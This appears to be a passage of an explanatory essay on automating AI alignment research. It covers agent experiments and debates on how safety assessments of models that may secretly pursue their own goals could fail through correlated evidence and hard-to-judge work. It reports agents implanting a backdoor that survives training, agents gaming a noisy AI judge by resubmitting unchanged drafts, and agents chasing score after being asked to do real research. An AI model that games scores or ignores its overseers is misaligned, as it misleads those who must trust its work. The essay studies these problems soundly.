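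In the project that went best, the agents had to give a model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour set off by a trigger, that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost at once, which made the score useless as a guide. They then designed harder tests of their own and found a method that passed them. The same thing happened in a rerun. The team thinks the project went well because the agents, with no score left to raise, were free to pursue the purpose of the task. This explanation is plausible but rests on one task. The agents' reports also became so hard to follow that the team struggled to verify the work.

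In the most open-ended project, agents wrote a blog post arguing that AI safety researchers had absorbed their opinions from Claude, and an AI judge scored the drafts. After about 150 submissions, the post had barely changed. The agents had worked out that the judge's scores varied at random, so they kept resubmitting the same text. When the team asked them to do good research instead, they still followed the original instruction to maximise the score.

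A rerun with a different Claude model, more time and no such requests mostly failed in the same way. One agent began collecting new data after a restart cleared its memory, but it went back to trying to raise its score as soon as it lost first place. Both runs also used the same main evidence, the share of code that Claude had contributed to Inspect, a program for testing AI models, so a reader of both reports might have thought that one confirmed the other. The team acknowledges that the assigned conclusion may have encouraged the agents to take the task less seriously. Three projects are also too few to show how common these failures are.

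### How careful safety research could still mislead

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, explain how such problems could lead to disaster even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They consider a plan in which each generation of agents works with people to research the safety of the next. The research leads to an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new model is to be secretly pursuing its own goals. If that likelihood is low enough, the developer deploys the model, which then helps assess its successor.

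Their argument starts from tasks that people judge badly. Some tasks lack clear criteria but are still easy to judge, such as recognising a bus in a photograph. It is harder to judge what an experiment on a small, deliberately flawed model shows about a much stronger one, and people may get it wrong in a consistent direction. Scientists have made many such errors. For example, most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and a better theory persuaded them otherwise. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their errors in time, because an optimistic assessment could lead to the release of a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

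This seems right about the final assessment, but less so about much of the everyday work, because developers learn from minor failures in models already in use. That feedback helps with future models to the extent that their serious failures resemble the minor ones. Judging how closely they do is part of the assessment.

The next premise is that training selects for errors that reviewers miss. Suppose an agent's work contains 80 obvious errors and 20 subtle ones, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of the obvious ones but 10 per cent of the subtle ones. They catch 74 and miss 26. Now suppose training on their feedback eliminates exactly the kinds of error they caught. The next batch contains 8 obvious errors and 18 subtle ones, of which the reviewers catch 9 and miss 17. The work has improved less than it seems, because the errors they catch have fallen by 88 per cent but the errors they miss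 have fallen by only 35 per cent. Bowkis and colleagues add that continued training could make the remaining errors harder to spot.

Reviewers may miss some errors because no human researcher would make them. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer who has never seen a colleague do this might not look for it. Most of the failures that researchers have catalogued in agents' papers, such as small samples and exaggerated claims, are familiar from human work. This is only mild evidence against the idea that agents make errors humans would not, because researchers could not have catalogued an error that nobody recognised.

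Other problems would get worse as the agents became more capable. The agents could write more than people have time to read, and a safety argument for a very capable model might use concepts that people can't follow.

### Ten papers that may count as one

Even if every paper is correct, people can combine them wrongly. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before anyone studies it, and ten papers each report a result that is three times as likely if the model is safe. If the results are independent, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by 3 ten times:

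3¹⁰ = 59,049

The odds are then 59,049 to 1 that the model is safe. But if all ten papers repeat one piece of evidence, that evidence counts once and the odds are 3 to 1.

Real papers usually fall between these extremes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose the theory has a 10 per cent chance of being false, whether or not the model is safe, and that if it is false, an unsafe model would produce the favourable results just as often as a safe one. If a safe model gives each favourable result 90 per cent of the time, and an unsafe one does so 30 per cent of the time when the theory is true, the odds are:

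0.9¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 10

| How the ten papers are related | Odds that the model is safe | Chance that it is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 59,049 to 1 | 0.002% |
| Sharing a theory that may be false | about 10 to 1 | 9% |
| Two groups of five, each repeating one piece of evidence | 9 to 1 | 10% |
| All repeating one piece of evidence | 3 to 1 | 25% |

When the papers share a theory, more papers of the same kind can't raise the odds that the model is safe above 10 to 1. Even a thousand would leave about a 9 per cent chance that it is unsafe. Reducing the doubt about the theory from 10 per cent to 1 per cent would raise the odds to about 100 to 1.

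Human researchers share assumptions too, but copies of one model also share weights and training data. The repeated results in the Arcadia project and the particle-detector study show that this can matter. Using models from several companies would probably solve only part of the problem. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the problem, because papers can be dependent as a group even when no two are correlated.

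The argument shows how a safety assessment could fail, but not how often. No one knows how large the shared errors are in a real body of alignment research, or how many a careful assessor would notice. Still, in the example, wrongly assuming independence can do great damage even when the numbers aren't extreme.

### Automating the testable work first

A year earlier, *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) had proposed a way to deal with work that is hard to judge. Some alignment research aims to improve a measurable score. Much of the rest resembles ordinary experimental science, which people have judged fairly well in fields such as physics and biology because further experiments can test its claims. Conceptual work, such as describing new threats or planning an overall strategy, is the hardest to judge because often people can only think and argue about it.

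Carlsmith would use agents first for experimental work, and then to improve the evaluation of conceptual work. They could run thousands of experiments on how training carries over to new tasks, how to detect problems inside a model, and how AI can help people judge difficult research. The agents would only need to be as good as the best human experts, so their work should be easier to judge than that of a far more capable system. Companies also have a commercial reason to develop methods for evaluating AI-generated research, because other sciences need them too, but the methods may arrive too late to help.

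In Anthropic's April study, a small example of this approach, agents improved a method for supervising models that know more than their supervisors. But the one method the team tried at production scale made no clear difference.

Someone also has to choose what to measure. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) treats designing metrics as part of conceptual research and considers it to be often the hardest part of an experimental project. Researchers might be better at designing a good training process than at measuring its results. If so, optimising the best available metrics could produce a less aligned model than following the process they believe in. In the August study, agents could reduce deception quickly because people had already decided how to measure it.

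Carlsmith accepts that combining evidence into a safety assessment is partly conceptual, so the disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is mostly about whether people can make the remaining judgements well enough without much help from AI. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can for the first agents that match top human experts. Bowkis and colleagues are also concerned with later generations, when agents would do most of the judging.

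Starting with testable work is sensible, and the example of the ten papers suggests it would help most in testing shared assumptions. Such experiments are far more useful than additional results that rely on the same assumption. But no number of agents can directly test assumptions about how a future model will behave when the stakes are real.

### Training on easier tasks and splitting up hard judgements

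Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to make agents better at tasks that people are bad at judging. One is to train them on related tasks with reliable answers and hope that the skill carries over. For example, developers could train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, then ask it to design an experiment that reveals whether a new model is honest.

The agent learns only what the existing tests measure, even though the two tasks look similar. If a model can pass those tests while being dishonest elsewhere, an agent could predict the results perfectly and still design a bad experiment. Developers chose the easier task because they couldn't judge the harder one, so they would also struggle to find out whether the skill had carried over. To rely on this approach, they would need either a much better theory of how training generalises or another way to check the agent's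 work.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which uses AI to help people judge work they couldn't judge alone. Many versions split a question into smaller ones. In debate, for instance, two AI agents argue for opposite answers until they have narrowed the dispute to a single step that a person can assess.

Splitting an assessment into parts helps only if the parts are much easier than the whole. Suppose a conclusion depends on five judgements and a person gets each one right 90 per cent of the time, independently. All five will be right only 59 per cent of the time (0.9⁵). At 98 per cent each, the figure rises to 90 per cent. Some parts of a safety assessment, such as judging how relevant an experiment on a small model is to a larger one, may stay difficult however finely people divide the assessment.

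Someone also has to combine the answers into an overall assessment. Debate works most naturally for a chain of logical steps, but a safety assessment combines many uncertain results that may share a hidden flaw. In the example with the shared theory, a person could judge all ten papers correctly, multiply the odds as if the papers were independent, and still be far too confident. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing methods have no satisfactory solution to this problem. Mapping the shared assumptions explicitly, as engineers do in some safety cases, is only a partial solution because the map can include only assumptions that somebody has noticed.

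They also suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies. A second agent would read only these and try to predict the original papers' conclusions, and the new studies would score higher if its predictions were more accurate. People would have fewer studies to check and fewer connections to consider. However, if the original papers all shared a false assumption, the new studies could reproduce it and still score well.

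Researchers can test both remedies on questions with known answers. Non-experts could use a method to judge work that experts can assess reliably, or agents could attempt research that people finished after the agents' training data ended. A remedy that failed these tests would be a poor choice for a safety assessment. Even a remedy that passed might not work on more capable models, whose mistakes might differ in kind.
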